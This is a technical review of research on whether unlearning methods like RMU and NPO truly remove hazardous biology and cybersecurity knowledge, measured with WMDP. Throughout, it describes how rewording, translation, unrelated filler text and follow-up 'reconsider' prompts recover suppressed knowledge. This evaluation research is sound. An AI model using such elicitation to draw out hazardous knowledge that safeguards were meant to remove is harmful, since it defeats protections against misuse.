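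Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, had a language model rewrite the WMDP biology questions in several ways. Most of the rewritten questions are ones an ordinary user might ask, despite the word "attacks" in the title. The four lettered options remained, so this part of the study changed the wording but not the format.

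They compared RMU with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to predict text on the forbidden subject as if it knew little about that subject. Both methods had been applied to Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5 per cent before unlearning. The table gives accuracy under the usual rule, which counts the letter the model rates most likely as its answer.

| Form of the question | RMU | ELM |
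|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Conversation between two people | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Poem | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| Technical terms removed | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| Technical terms replaced by defined variables | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Translations into ten languages | 27.4 to 30.6 | 28.8 to 32.8 |
| Unrelated text placed before the question | 30.7 to 33.4 | 39.8 to 57.1 |

RMU's score changes little, and its best result is about 3 points above its score on the original wording. If the model's answers to two versions of a question were unrelated, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this gain could be mostly chance. A second set of results in the same paper gives the conversations a score of 30.4 instead of 28.9, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two.

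Jang and colleagues do not tabulate the original model's scores on the reworded questions, so the retained shares are uncertain. This has a limited effect on the result for RMU. Even if the original Zephyr-7B had scored only 45 per cent on the conversations, RMU's score of 28.9 per cent would be a retained share of 0.20, compared with 0.13 on the original wording.

Rewriting the question makes almost no difference to ELM's accuracy, so testing only paraphrases and translations would have suggested that ELM removes knowledge about as well as RMU. But adding unrelated text before the unchanged question raises accuracy to between 40 and 57 per cent, depending on the language of that text. If the added text does not affect the original model's accuracy, the highest of these scores corresponds to a retained share of 0.77, compared with 0.12 for the question alone, which gives an overfitting gap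 of 0.65.

In the paper's further tests, the same filler raised the scores of all five ELM models, which include versions of Mistral and Llama 3, to between 47 and 59 per cent. Jang and colleagues do not know why it works, but they suggest that the way the model splits the text into tokens may disrupt the suppression. Most of the missing answers were still in the model, and the public score of 30.2 did not reveal this difference between the two methods.

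They also tested seven other methods or variants on Llama 3, and no rewording or filler raised any of these models' scores by more than four points. This result is less impressive for four of the seven, because those models scored between 37 and 50 per cent on a 100-question sample of MMLU, and a model that has become worse at everything will also do badly on reworded questions.

### When RMU answers with a letter

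The usual scoring rule ignores what the model would write. Jang and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether the model's most likely next token was one of the four answer letters. With the original wording, the RMU model's top token was a letter on only 36.9 per cent of questions. On the rest, the model would have begun with something else, such as an explanation or gibberish.

| RMU's most likely next token | Share of questions | Accuracy by letter probabilities |
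|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 63.1% | 25.2% |
| All questions | 100% | 30.2% |

The model gave a letter on about 470 questions and was right on 183, where guessing would get about 118. On the other 803 questions, its most likely letter was right 202 times, where guessing would get 201. Nearly all of RMU's small margin over chance therefore comes from the questions on which the model gave a letter.

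RMU may leave knowledge in place and mainly stop the model from answering. Jang and colleagues treat the higher accuracy in the first group as some support for this. The second group is evidence against a simple version of the idea, in which the model retains the answer but writes something else. If that were happening, the right letter should still tend to rank above the other three, but it does not. Accuracy in this group stayed between 24 and 27 per cent across all the rewordings.

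The questions in the first group may also be easier. RMU may leave questions with little specialised vocabulary almost undisturbed, and general biology may be enough to answer them. In that case, 38.9 per cent would reflect which questions the model answered, and would be weak evidence of hidden hazardous knowledge.

The original model's accuracy on the same 470 questions would help settle this. If it were 66.5 per cent there too, the model would have kept a third of its margin over chance after RMU, but if it were 85 per cent, the share would be under a quarter. A biologist would have to read the questions to test whether they are also less hazardous.

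The share of answers that are letters also depends heavily on the wording. It was 22.7 per cent for the conversations and 51.6 per cent for one of the translations, while accuracy measured from letter probabilities barely changed. An evaluator who grades what the model writes could mistake this difference for a change in knowledge.

### Why the 2024 study seems more damaging

Doshi and Stickland (2024) are much harsher in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, concluding that RMU and the older method LLMU fail to unlearn. They report that simple rephrasing or added examples can raise accuracy more than tenfold, with a rise of 1,750 per cent in one case.

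They applied both methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, they used the model that Li and colleagues had released, which Jang and colleagues also tested later. They asked each question in up to 42 other ways. Seventeen of these put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics, before the real one. The other 25 included poems, conversations, filler text, simpler vocabulary and translations into eleven languages. For each model, they report the variant with the highest accuracy.

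Much of the apparent recovery comes from how they graded the answers the models gave, because an answer without a valid letter counted as wrong. Under this rule, a model that rarely gives a letter scores far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and anything that gets it to pick a letter more often raises its score, even if it picks at random. The increase of 1,750 per cent is a rise from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, and both scores are worse than guessing.

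Their selection rule made low starting scores more likely. For the models they trained themselves, they looked for a version that scored below 20 per cent on the forbidden subject while keeping reasonable general ability. Since 20 per cent is below chance, the rule selects models that often fail to answer.

It is possible to correct roughly for the missing letters. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on the answered questions alone, which reveals how many questions each model answered. If $a$ is the reported accuracy and $v$ the share of questions with a valid answer, crediting every other question with a guess gives

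$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a + 25\,(1-v).$$

Jang and colleagues use the same convention in their charts. The correction raises RMU's figure on the original wording from 14.6 to 30.3 per cent, almost exactly the 30.2 per cent that the letter probabilities give. The results for biology are as follows.

| Model and method | Reported, original wording | Reported, best variant | Corrected, original wording | Corrected, best variant |
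|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 25.4 | 36.8 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

For RMU on Zephyr-7B, translating the questions doubles accuracy, but the gain shrinks to about one point after accounting for how often the model answers. Translation raised the share of questions it answered from 37 to 91 per cent, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 39 to 32 per cent. Choosing the best of 42 variants also raises the score. A model that guessed independently each time would reach between 27 and 28 per cent on its best variant.

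The result in the last row holds after the correction. After unlearning with LLMU, Llama-3-8B scores 26.7 per cent on the English questions and 43.2 per cent on the translated ones, while the original model scored 71.0 per cent on the English ones. The retained share therefore rises from 0.04 to about 0.40. The second figure may be higher, since the original model would probably also do worse in translation, but Doshi and Stickland do not report its scores on reworded questions. LLMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65 to 51 per cent, so it damaged general abilities without removing the knowledge.

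RMU did worse when used to remove biology as a whole, with Wikipedia articles as the forget corpus and MMLU's biology and medicine questions as the test. On Llama-3-8B, adding five solved law questions to the prompt raised the corrected score from about 29 to about 40 per cent, compared with 69.6 for the original model. The retained share rose from 0.08 to roughly 0.35. RMU's stability on the WMDP questions therefore does not carry over to every subject and setting.

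The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find little extra knowledge in the released RMU model when they reword the WMDP biology questions. Jang and colleagues conclude that answer formatting better explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. That explanation is fair for RMU in this setting, but it does not account for LLMU's results on Llama-3-8B. Doshi and Stickland base their conclusion partly on training the models further, which is a different kind of test.

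### Asking again in the same conversation

People often ask a chatbot to check its answer. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested the effect of this request on the real WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. They compared RMU with several versions of gradient ascent and NPO. They read every answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model could not lose points for failing to write a letter.

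In the simplest test, the user asks the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. Pan and Wang also ran the original models through the same conversation, so proper retained shares can be calculated. The table shows RMU and NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set, which was the version of NPO with the largest recovery.

| Biology questions | First answer | After reconsidering | Retained share, first answer | Retained share, after reconsidering |
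|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| with NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| with RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | – | – |
| with NPO | 25.5 | 36.6 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| with RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On Llama-3-8B, NPO's first answers score at chance, but one neutral follow-up restores more than two thirds of the original margin above chance. RMU shows no such recovery.

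In another test, the user tells the model that its first answer was wrong, and the evaluator removes that option. This feedback raises the raw scores, so that even a model that guessed both times would end at 50 per cent. A better measure is accuracy on only the questions the model first got wrong, where a guess among the remaining three options succeeds a third of the time. On these questions in biology, the gradient ascent and NPO models chose correctly 51 to 68 per cent of the time, and the RMU models 35 and 37 per cent.

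On the cybersecurity questions, five of the six Zephyr-7B models treated with gradient ascent or NPO scored exactly 26.57 per cent in the first round. Models that had lost knowledge in different ways would be unlikely to get identical scores. The most likely explanation is that each model chose the same letter almost every time, and that this letter is correct for 528 of the 1,987 questions. Asking the models to think again then weakens this preference and lets their remaining knowledge affect the choice.

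Careful researchers might have rejected most of these models anyway. In Pan and Wang's own tests, the gradient ascent and NPO models trained on biology scored between 23 and 30 per cent on MMLU, which is near chance, while the originals scored 55 and 57. The recovery shows that the trained models' WMDP scores were misleading, but their low MMLU scores were already a reason to doubt them.

Pan and Wang also put five questions, with feedback on each answer, before the one they scored. This raised some gradient ascent and NPO scores by up to about ten points. When the five questions came from WMDP, however, RMU's biology score on Zephyr-7B fell from 31.0 to 25.3 per cent, and Pan and Wang describe this as stronger forgetting. But the same WMDP questions also lowered the model's MMLU score from 54.3 to 25.3 per cent, while five sociology questions did not lower it, which suggests another explanation.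 Hazardous text near the start of a prompt seems to disrupt whatever comes after it, as with the planted virus option in the distractor experiment.

RMU may therefore be stable under rewording and conversation because the knowledge is gone, or because the disturbance reacts to the subject in any wording and blocks the answer. Pan and Wang suspect the second, because the RMU models often kept their answer even when the user said it was wrong. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B changed only 18 per cent of its wrong biology answers, while the original model changed nearly all.

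### Questions without answer choices

Removing the answer options changes a question more than rewording it does, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Epifantsev and colleagues made an open-ended version of all 3,668 WMDP questions and had to rephrase only 830 of them, mostly to remove phrases such as "which of the following". For the rest, deleting the options was enough.

Grading the answers is harder. "What sugar can ordinary baker's yeast not ferment?" has several right answers, including xylose, which was not among the multiple-choice options. An evaluator who accepts only "lactose" will count some knowledge as missing when the model still has it. The original model would lose points in the same way, which is another reason to test it too.

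A model may also refuse a question that it can answer. Epifantsev and colleagues put each open question eight or ten times to two models that had not been through unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both refused a substantial number of the questions, though Llama did so much more often than Qwen. When the same questions came with options, the models almost never refused, and they were right about as often on the questions they had refused before as on the others. An evaluator who counts refusals as lost knowledge will therefore overstate what unlearning removed.

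*Unlearners Can Lie* examines the same problem in unlearned models, using open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions. The model refused or admitted uncertainty on 1.9 per cent of them before unlearning and on 1.4 per cent after unlearning with RMU. RMU models tend to make up answers instead, so a fluent answer does not prove that the model knows the subject. One model, for example, invented a description of a withdrawn painkiller.

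A model trained to say "I don't know" showed the opposite mismatch, often refusing open questions but keeping high accuracy when it was given the answer options again. Applying the same training after RMU raised the refusal rate to 63.4 per cent, but the model refused only 26.2 per cent of questions both times it was asked them.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the added option's position, models treated with NPO chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the sentence about the weather 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. The models had been avoiding the first four letters, regardless of what the options said.

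Neither paper grades an unlearned model's open answers for correctness. They show what can go wrong in such a test, but not how much biology an RMU model can still explain in its own words. Fill-in-the-blank questions are a compromise between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but so far they have mainly been used on models trained on filtered data.

### Paraphrases and translations of invented facts

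The broadest study of wording is *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026). It mainly used facts about invented authors from TOFU and mostly invented stories and biographies from LUME, a similar benchmark, and it included no hazardous knowledge. The researchers taught models these facts in one language, removed them in that language, and then asked about them in 173 others. They also sorted English paraphrases into 25 types, from changes in punctuation to changes in sentence structure.

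As TOFU's invented authors allow, Skow and colleagues trained comparison models that had never seen the facts to be forgotten, so they did not have to assume a floor. They define residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{never taught}}},$$

where $p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the words of the right answer. This is the retained share with a measured floor and with probabilities in place of accuracy. They also stopped each unlearning run soon after it had removed about 95 per cent of the access in the original language, so that every method started the comparison from a similar point.

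The figures below are the average percentages of access that each method removed.

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff, gradient ascent with training on a retain set | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |

RMU appears to remove the knowledge completely when tested in the language of the unlearning texts, but more than a third of the access remains when both question and answer are in another language. GradDiff's score of 110.5 means that the right answer became less likely than in a model that had never learned it, which suggests damage rather than better forgetting.

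RMU's 63.5 per cent doesn't contradict its stable scores on translated WMDP questions. Skow and colleagues used smaller models, stopped early and measured the probability of a written answer rather than a choice among letters. The facts had also barely spread to other languages before unlearning. Teaching raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the original language but only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, so the third of the access that RMU left is small in absolute terms.

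In one example, a model underwent unlearning with Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. Afterwards, when a question about an invented author was written in that alphabet, the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.001. When the same question was written in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 before unlearning to 0.955 after it. The fact, the language and the expected answer were the same in both cases, so the method had fitted the script of the question.

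Phrasing within English mattered too. After unlearning, a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.83 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.62 when the prompt was a direct question with the details in a different order. Skow and colleagues do not give the probabilities for these prompts before unlearning, so part of the difference may already have existed.

These results show that unlearning can be fitted to the form of a question, but not how often this happens with hazardous biology. A model learns about an invented author from a few sentences in a short extra round of training, whereas it learns virology from many texts, in many wordings and several languages. That variety may make the knowledge either harder to remove or easier to elicit in another way.

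Papers that introduce new methods often test reworded questions only on invented facts. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) test their method with paraphrased questions about TOFU's invented authors, but for WMDP they describe only hazardous-knowledge accuracy and MMLU. Adding a similar test for hazardous knowledge would take little work, since Jang and colleagues have released their evaluation framework and Epifantsev and colleagues have released their open-ended questions.

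## What a model without the hazardous knowledge would score

The retained shares so far have mostly used 25 per cent as the floor. That assumes a model without the hazardous knowledge would guess blindly, which a working model seldom has to do. Here is an invented question from a baking test:

> What does gluten do in bread dough?
> A. It sweetens the crumb
> B. It forms an elastic network that holds the gas from the yeast, so the dough can rise
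> C. It kills the yeast
> D. It colours the crust

Someone who has never baked might pick B because it is the longest and most detailed answer, or rule out C because nobody would add yeast only to kill it. The test might also ask how many grams make a kilogram, which isn't baking knowledge. A model that had lost only its baking knowledge should therefore score above 25, and a score of exactly 25 may mean it has lost something else too.

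Some recent work still leaves out the score a model would get by guessing. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) defines unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where higher is better. Guessing scores 0.75 by this measure, and getting every question wrong scores a perfect 1.

### Answering without seeing the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, measured how well models can pick the right answer from the answer choices alone. They deleted the questions from three standard tests, including MMLU, and showed four open models only the options, after a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than a rule that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 points, on a commonsense test with human-written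 right answers and wrong answers generated by a language model. Larger models tended to gain more.

They found no sign that the models had memorised the tests. Some options looked plausible in isolation, but this did not fully explain the scores, so the models were probably comparing the options with one another. The models also sometimes worked out the missing question. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 70B chose the right answer after inventing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42 per cent of those questions meant the same as the original.

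This complicates any estimate of the floor, because a person who works out the question from the four options about gluten is using baking knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports the same strategy in models that reason in writing before they answer, and disputes that success without the question is always a flaw. A knowledgeable model may therefore score higher on the choices alone than an ignorant model could.

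Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested twelve models on 820 commonsense questions designed to expose reliance on shortcuts in the answer choices, and found no such reliance when the models also saw the question. This is some reason to trust scores from before unlearning, but a model that no longer knows the answer may be more likely to fall back on the choices.

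TOFU gives a cleaner demonstration because its questions are about invented authors, whom no model can know about in advance. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that Gemma 2 9B still got at least 63 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right without any training on these authors. In the paper's printed example, guessing among the six options would succeed about 17 per cent of the time, but every wrong option contains a word such as "mistakenly" or "inaccurately" that suggests it is wrong. Before measuring forgetting, the researchers removed the questions that the untrained model could answer.

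### Shortcut questions in WMDP biology

The WMDP biology questions have similar weaknesses. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest choice is correct in 42 per cent of them. *Deep Ignorance* puts the figure at 46 per cent, perhaps because the two teams measured length or settled ties differently. By either count, a program that always chose the longest answer, without using any biology, would score more than ten points above the 31.2 that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU.

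Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct when they appear. Farrell and colleagues found that their small test model, gemma-2b-it, tended to choose "All of the above" even when they moved it to the top of the list, where it makes little sense.

They wanted to test unlearning only on facts that the model really knew, so they asked each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The model had answered 560 questions correctly in the standard order, but only 172 in every order. This selection did not remove the shortcuts. With the question deleted, the model still chose the right answer to 39 of the 172 in all 24 orders. If an unlearned model kept those 39 and guessed on the other 133, it would score about 42 per cent on this set.

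*Deep Ignorance* used the same idea to sort the whole biology set. It gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer choices, and they scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent. It classed the 405 questions that all three models got right as shortcut questions. The remaining 868 of the 1,273 questions form a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

Luck can't explain the 405 questions that all three models got right. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Even with their actual scores, that number would be only about 179 if each model's correct answers were independent of the others'. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation for Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared.

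The name "robust" is slightly too strong, though. After subtracting the 405 from each model's total, the three models still got between 27 and 34 per cent of the robust questions right without seeing them. Those figures probably understate the remaining shortcuts, because the researchers had removed the questions all three models got right, and a fourth model might succeed on others. Some of the 405 may also be sound questions whose right answer a good biologist would recognise as the only true statement. The split is still useful, because a model without the hazardous knowledge should do much better on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones.

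### Models that never read the hazardous texts

The most direct way to find the floor is to train a model that never had the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends, as a general standard for unlearning, that evaluators compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data, rather than judge it by its outputs alone. This is easy for small models and invented facts, but for hazardous biology it means training a language model from scratch on filtered text, which is the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*.

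The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material. They trained one model on all of this data. For the others, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from the papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

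The "strong filter" dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8 per cent in the first stage and 9 per cent in the second. The "weak filter" was identical in the first stage. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so only 5 per cent were removed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

They scored each model on the full biology set, on its two parts, and on a fill-in-the-blank version that omits the options from the prompt. For that version, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because the researchers left out 197 that make no sense without their options.

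| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite add up, since its two parts imply 39.3 overall. Another table in the paper gives 35.4 on the robust questions, which would remove most of the discrepancy.)

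The filtered models score about 40 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25, although they have read very little of the hazardous material. Without the options, they score at chance, so much of their margin above guessing seems to come from the options. The options help even on the robust questions, where both filtered models score more than five standard errors above 25 per cent.

The filtered models might have scored lower because the filters had also removed exam-style biology questions, so the models had less practice with the format. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, after filtering those too. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them hardly changed. The filtered models also kept their general ability, averaging 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9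 with the weak one on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.1 for the unfiltered model.

A filtered model is a better reference than random guessing because it can still read a question, rule out silly answers and use ordinary biology. Its score reflects all the abilities a developer would want an unlearned model to keep. But it is an imperfect reference for several reasons, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

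Some hazardous knowledge may have got past the filters, which would make 40 too high. The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in a labelled sample. The fill-in-the-blank test is not sensitive enough to rule out some remaining knowledge, because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it. Given the sampling error, the retained share could be as high as 0.18 for the strong filter and 0.39 for the weak one.

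The filters also removed a lot of harmless text, which would make 40 too low. In the researchers' test on a varied sample of labelled documents, more than half of those the blocklist flagged were harmless. The models are also weak by current standards, and a more capable model could probably infer more from the answer choices. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scores 89 per cent on the shortcut questions. A proper reference for a given model would be the same model trained on filtered data, but the computing contract for this project's training runs came to $476,000.

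Two other filtering experiments show how much the floor depends on the model and the test. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, their largest filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Perhaps the wrong answers in those exams are harder to spot, or models of this size are poor at exploiting patterns. A floor of 40 can't apply to Chen and colleagues' models, because even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7 on WMDP questions.

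### The biology floor for Zephyr-7B

No filtered twin of Zephyr-7B exists, so its floor has to be a range. For the upper end, take the strongly filtered model's 39.9. For a lower estimate, suppose that all of that model's success on the robust questions came from leaked knowledge. An ignorant model would then guess on those 868 questions and keep the filtered model's 49.1 per cent on the 405 shortcut questions:

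$$\text{floor} = \frac{868 \times 25 + 405 \times 49.1}{1273} \approx 32.7$$

| Assumed biology floor | RMU's retained share |
|---|---|
| 25.0 (blind guessing) | 0.16 |
| 32.7 (guessing on robust questions only) | −0.05 |
| 39.9 (strongly filtered model) | −0.37 |

Neither of the two higher floors leaves any of the original margin. RMU's score of 31.2 has a sampling error of 1.3 points, so it is close to the lower of these two floors but clearly below the higher one. If the higher one is correct, RMU has gone well past the target.

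The choice of floor also affects the overfitting gap. New questions with four options of equal length would have a lower floor than the public ones. Using 25 as the floor for both sets would then overstate the retained share more on the public questions than on the new ones, which would hide part of the gap.

### Harmless questions in WMDP cybersecurity

The clearest reason for a higher floor in the cybersecurity set is that some of its questions are harmless. A person who read 128 of them for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found that 20, or 15.6 per cent, tested knowledge that was not dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, which anyone who administers a computer should know.

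If $b$ is the share of harmless questions and $a_b$ the model's accuracy on them, a model that guesses on everything else scores

$$\text{floor} = 25\,(1-b) + a_b\,b.$$

Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58 per cent on the whole set. If it also gets 58 per cent of the harmless questions right, the floor is

$$\frac{108 \times 25 + 20 \times 58}{128} \approx 30.2.$$

The paper calls this conservative because the harmless questions tend to be basic and should be easier for the model than the rest. If it answers all 20 correctly, the floor rises to 36.7. The paper's target range for unlearning is 30 to 37. Its own method scored 37, at the top of that range, but a model that missed some harmless questions and still knew some hazardous answers could also score 37.

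Zephyr-7B started at 44.0, so the same sum gives

$$\frac{108 \times 25 + 20 \times 44}{128} \approx 28.0$$

if it keeps that accuracy on the harmless questions, and again 36.7 if it answers them all. RMU's score of 28.2 is almost exactly at the lower floor and 8.5 points below the higher one. The retained share is 0.17 with a floor of 25, 0.01 with a floor of 28.0, and about −1.2 with a floor of 36.7.

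Zephyr-7B's original score of 65 per cent on MMLU's computer security questions suggests a figure in between. If it did equally well on the harmless WMDP questions, the floor would be 31.3, and RMU's score would be about three standard errors below that. RMU lowered the MMLU score to 45 per cent. A model that got 45 per cent of the harmless questions right and guessed on the others would score 28.1, almost exactly RMU's 28.2. The match may be a coincidence, but RMU's score is compatible with the loss of all the hazardous knowledge and a good deal of ordinary computer security knowledge as well.

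These floors are rough. With 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, the true share could be between about 10 and 23 per cent, which widens the range for Zephyr-7B's floor to between 27 and 42. Another reader might classify some of the questions differently. The calculation also assumes that the model guesses blindly on the other 108 questions, so any that can be answered by a shortcut would raise the floor further.

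### What a score at or below the floor can mean

A model may score at the floor because it has lost the hazardous knowledge but kept its other abilities. It may also score at or below the floor because it has lost general skill in the subject, or because it can no longer choose the letter that matches the answer it knows. The WMDP score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but other measurements can, at least partly.

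| Measurement | Only the hazardous knowledge is gone | General skill is lost too | Answering is disrupted on hazardous topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut questions | Well above chance | Lower | Near chance |
| Ordinary questions in a nearby subject | Unchanged | Lower | Mostly unchanged |
| Letters chosen | Fairly even | Fairly even | Often skewed to one letter |
| Questions with the answer supplied in a passage | Mostly right | Depends on what was lost | Often wrong |

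The first row needs no new questions, because the 405 shortcut questions are already known. The filtered models scored 14 and 23 points higher on them than on the robust questions. Zephyr-7B got about 397 biology questions right after RMU. If it was guessing on the robust questions, it would have got about 217 of them right, and the other 180 correct answers would be 44 per cent of the shortcut questions. That would be nearly as good as the strongly filtered model, and good evidence of clean removal. But the model could also have reached 397 by scoring 31 per cent on both parts, which would suggest that RMU had also disrupted its use of the answer choices. Reporting the published score separately for shortcut and robust questions would help show which happened.

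To measure general skill, evaluators need questions close to the hazardous subject but outside it, because the MMLU average dilutes any damage across 57 subjects. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports college biology and college medicine scores alongside the WMDP biology score. *Deep Ignorance* uses high-school and college biology but leaves out virology and medical genetics, because they overlap too much with what the filter is meant to remove.

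A broken answer format often shows in the letters. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, the model answered "A" on 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent before. Asking each question in all 24 orders can remove the effect of such a preference. Suppose the model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of one part that depends on the letter and another that depends on the content:

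$$\text{score}(\text{letter } l, \text{option } o) = s_l + k_o$$

Each option appears under each letter in six of the 24 orders. Averaging over all 24 makes the letter part the same for every option, so only $k_o$ decides which one ranks highest. If the right answer then ranks highest much more often than the floor predicts, the low score came from the letters and not from missing knowledge. Real models won't follow the sum exactly, but the test needs only 24 times as many evaluations. Jang and colleagues addressed a related fault when they split the results for RMU by whether the model would have answered with a letter at all.

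A more direct test is to give the model the answer. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget corpus, with instructions not to make the right answer the longest. It then tested models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as expected of a model that lacks the facts but can read. The paper also tested circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, trains a finished model to distort its activations on hazardous text. Those models still failed when given the abstract, so missing facts can't be the whole reason for their low scores.

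A developer may welcome that failure, since it also stops the model from helping someone who pastes in a dangerous paper. But it makes the ordinary WMDP score a misleading measure of knowledge. Circuit breaking scored lower than filtering on the robust questions, so it would rank as the better method by multiple-choice accuracy, but the filtered models scored slightly lower on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

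Fill-in-the-blank scores can mislead in the opposite direction. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) tried a training objective that directly lowers the score a model assigns to the next word of a hazardous answer. This strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still recognise it among four choices. Such a model would resemble the filtered ones, scoring near chance on the blanks and higher when it sees the options. An evaluator could tell them apart by comparing the model's score on the robust questions with its score on the same choices without the questions. If adding the questions helps it much more than it helps a filtered model, the unlearned model probably still knows some of the answers.

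## Whether low-scoring models still hold the knowledge

Suppose two models each score 25 per cent on a baking test. The first model's weights hold no trace of the fact that yeast can't ferment lactose, so the knowledge is absent. The second model's weights still encode the fact, but it never affects the model's answers, so the knowledge is present but unexpressed. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the answers. The difference matters once somebody alters the models, because a small change may be enough for the second to express the fact, whereas the first would have to get it from outside.

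Deeb and Roger define absence precisely for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a world in which the other year is correct, and a model that goes through training and unlearning there. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights give no clue to which world the model came from. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the true answer, the condition is

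$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Looking for the answer in the activations

Li and colleagues looked for unexpressed knowledge in models after RMU. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations at one layer and predict which of the four options is correct. They used half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing, layer by layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The team concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

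The result is good evidence against one way the knowledge could be hidden, in which the model still computes the answer but its last layers suppress it. If that were happening, a probe on the middle layers should have found the answer.

A probe that finds nothing in a model's activations leaves open whether the knowledge is still in the weights, because activations show only what the model computes for a particular prompt. In Zephyr-7B, RMU scrambles the activations at layer 7 of 32, so the later layers receive noise and may never retrieve the knowledge, even though RMU hasn't changed their weights. A probe would then find nothing. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters only three layers. Deeb and Roger add that probes fail on RMU models that people have still jailbroken.

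The probes also had little training data. Zephyr-7B's activation vector has 4,096 numbers, which gives a four-way probe more than 16,000 weights to fit. With only about 640 biology questions to fit them to, the probe could easily miss a faint trace of the knowledge.

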